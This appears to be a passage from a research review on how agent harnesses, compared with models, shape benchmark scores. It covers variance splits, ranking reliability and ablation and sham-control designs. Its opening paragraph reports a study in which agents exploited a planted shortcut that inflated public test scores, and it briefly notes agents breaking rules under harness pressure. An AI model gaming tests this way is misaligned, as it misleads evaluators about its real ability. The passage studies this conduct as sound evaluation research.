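The choice between ordinary harnesses may also have little effect on conduct. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Each agent first ran in its usual harness, then GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran again in OpenCode with the same instructions. With all versions of the task weighted equally, the cheating rate rose by 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Sonnet, but neither change was statistically significant.

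The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 ran from −3.8 to 13.2 points. The gap between the two models shrank from about 20 points in their developers' harnesses to 9 in OpenCode, though the matched runs weren't all the same for both models. Because the instructions didn't change, the result doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that agents broke more rules when a harness pressed them to continue.

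### Why benchmarks disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Dan and colleagues. They also tested each of three models with each of three harnesses, on 100 software tasks with two runs each. Switching from the most basic harness to the fullest raised a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed it by at most 5 points. They report that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

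We can't compare that ratio directly with the 0.3% from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One describes differences between average scores, and the other describes single runs, where luck and the difficulty of the task account for nearly everything. If we consider only the differences between the nine average scores in each study, the shares are:

| | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
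| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Part of the disagreement came from the unit of measurement, since changing it turned 0.3% into 9%. The rest is real, and much of it is explained by the researchers' choice of models and harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with similar leaderboard scores and deliberately chose very different harnesses. Their basic harness had no retries, context compression or error recovery, while the fullest could detect loops and return to an earlier checkpoint. Dan and colleagues used three working harnesses, all with room for a million tokens of context, and one of their models was clearly weaker than the others. Their two stronger models solved at least 95% of tasks with every harness, so no harness could improve those models' results much.

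Six of the nine comparisons between pairs of models and harnesses showed a change of ranking, but chance alone will change some rankings when models score this close together. Each score in the smaller study came from 200 runs, so its standard error could be as large as 3.5 points.

*ARC-AGI-3* had another kind of difference, because one harness removed information the model had been using. A harness probably matters most when it supplies or withholds something the model can't replace. It matters less when the model can do the same job another way, for example by editing a file from the command line without a special tool.

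A larger analysis, Hardy, Azam and colleagues' *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), suggests that no single ratio applies everywhere. It estimates how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 means perfect agreement. Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 for a web-browsing test to 0.852 for an earlier version of the code-reproduction test that Nadgir and colleagues used. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and the 95% interval for web browsing runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

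### The objection that people deploy the whole system

The shop's owner has little need to isolate the model's contribution when she is choosing between two complete products, because nobody can use a model without a harness. She should compare the products as they are and count the harness's retries in their favour. Hardy and colleagues found that leaderboards rank complete systems reliably, with values between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models, the values were between 0.148 and 0.841. When a model happens to suit a harness particularly well, the good fit is an advantage of the product but a source of error in a claim about the model.

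Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that people deploy the harness along with the model, but argue that a comparison of models still has to isolate the model, or at least disclose the harness. The owner also needs to separate the model's contribution from the harness's if she changes the software.

But they go too far in treating recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks as properties of the harness that a better model wouldn't improve. A model can't respond to an error message that the harness hides, but models respond differently to the messages they do receive. GPT-4o corrected its page number in some runs and not in others, with the harness unchanged. GPT-5.1 returned to its goal after taking over GPT-4o mini's investments, while Qwen3-235B drifted further in the same simulation.

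### The objection that thin harnesses add chores

A very thin harness can make a model look worse than it is. At L2 in ComtradeBench, the model has to write out every cleaned record itself. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but scored zero at L2 because it typically submitted no data. That zero is evidence of a submission problem but provides little information about how Llama handles faults.

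One task was impossible to complete because its 750 records, at about 54 tokens each, required about 40,500 tokens of output, and the models could write only 6,000 or 12,000. Even a model that made no mistakes would have scored at most 0.26 or 0.46, respectively. None of the six models tested scored above 0.127, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues left the task out of their main results.

So removing as much software as possible doesn't isolate the model's judgement. A tester should leave clerical work to the harness unless the claim is about clerical work. For example, the tea shop's harness can put an order into the supplier's file format, as long as the model still chooses the field names. In a test of accurate copying, the model should write out the records itself.

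It also helps to test the effect of what the thin harness removed. If a model fails without its notes, the tester can restore only the notes. A large improvement would mean the model had lacked a place to write things down, which is different from being unable to notice its mistakes.

### Designs that separate the two

At a minimum, a tester needs to run two models in each of two harnesses, as in the example of A and B, with the same tasks, time limits and scorer. The tester can then report all four scores and the interaction between model and harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend also counting how often the ranking of the models changes. Running a script with no model is another simple check. In ComtradeBench, such a script scored 96.8.

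More tasks can't replace more harnesses. Hardy and colleagues show that even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is the variance from how well each model suits each harness, and $n_H$ is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. On the web-browsing test, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

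Crossing whole harnesses doesn't reveal which of their functions matters, because harnesses usually differ in several functions at once. A tester can find out by removing one function at a time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose this as a next step, but their own three harnesses also differed in several functions.

Removing functions singly can also mislead if two of them do the same job. Suppose the shop's harness both fetches the new order form after a rejection and reminds the model each morning to compare stock with open orders:

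| Order form | Reminder | Months in which the agent recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 88% |
| No | Yes | 86% |
| No | No | 40% |

Removing either function lowers the score by at most 4 points, so each looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it by 50. The tester therefore has to include the version with neither. Five functions would give 32 possible harnesses, and few people have the resources to test them all over a simulated month. Testers can instead remove functions one at a time from the full harness and add them one at a time to the bare harness, which requires fewer tests. If a function matters only in the bare harness, something else in the full one probably does the same job.

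Removing a reminder takes away both the advice and the extra turn in which it arrived. Medical researchers handle a similar problem with sham treatments, which imitate everything about a treatment except the part that is supposed to work. In the shop, a sham reminder would arrive at the same time as the real one and be about as long, but would contain nothing useful. The marker-only messages in Lee and colleagues' study of persistence were a control of this kind.

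Suppose the agent recovers in 50% of months with no message, 62% with the sham reminder and 65% with the real one. The extra turn then accounts for 12 of the 15 added points and the advice for 3, so in most of the additional recoveries the model could recover without the advice once it had another turn. If the figures were 50%, 51% and 65%, the advice would account for 14 of the 15 points.

A tester can also use a sham checker that approves every action without looking at it. If the agent places fewer bad orders with the sham than with no checker, being told about the checks has made it more careful. If fewer bad orders reach the supplier with the real checker but not with the sham, the checker is catching them, and the owner should expect more to get through when she switches it off.
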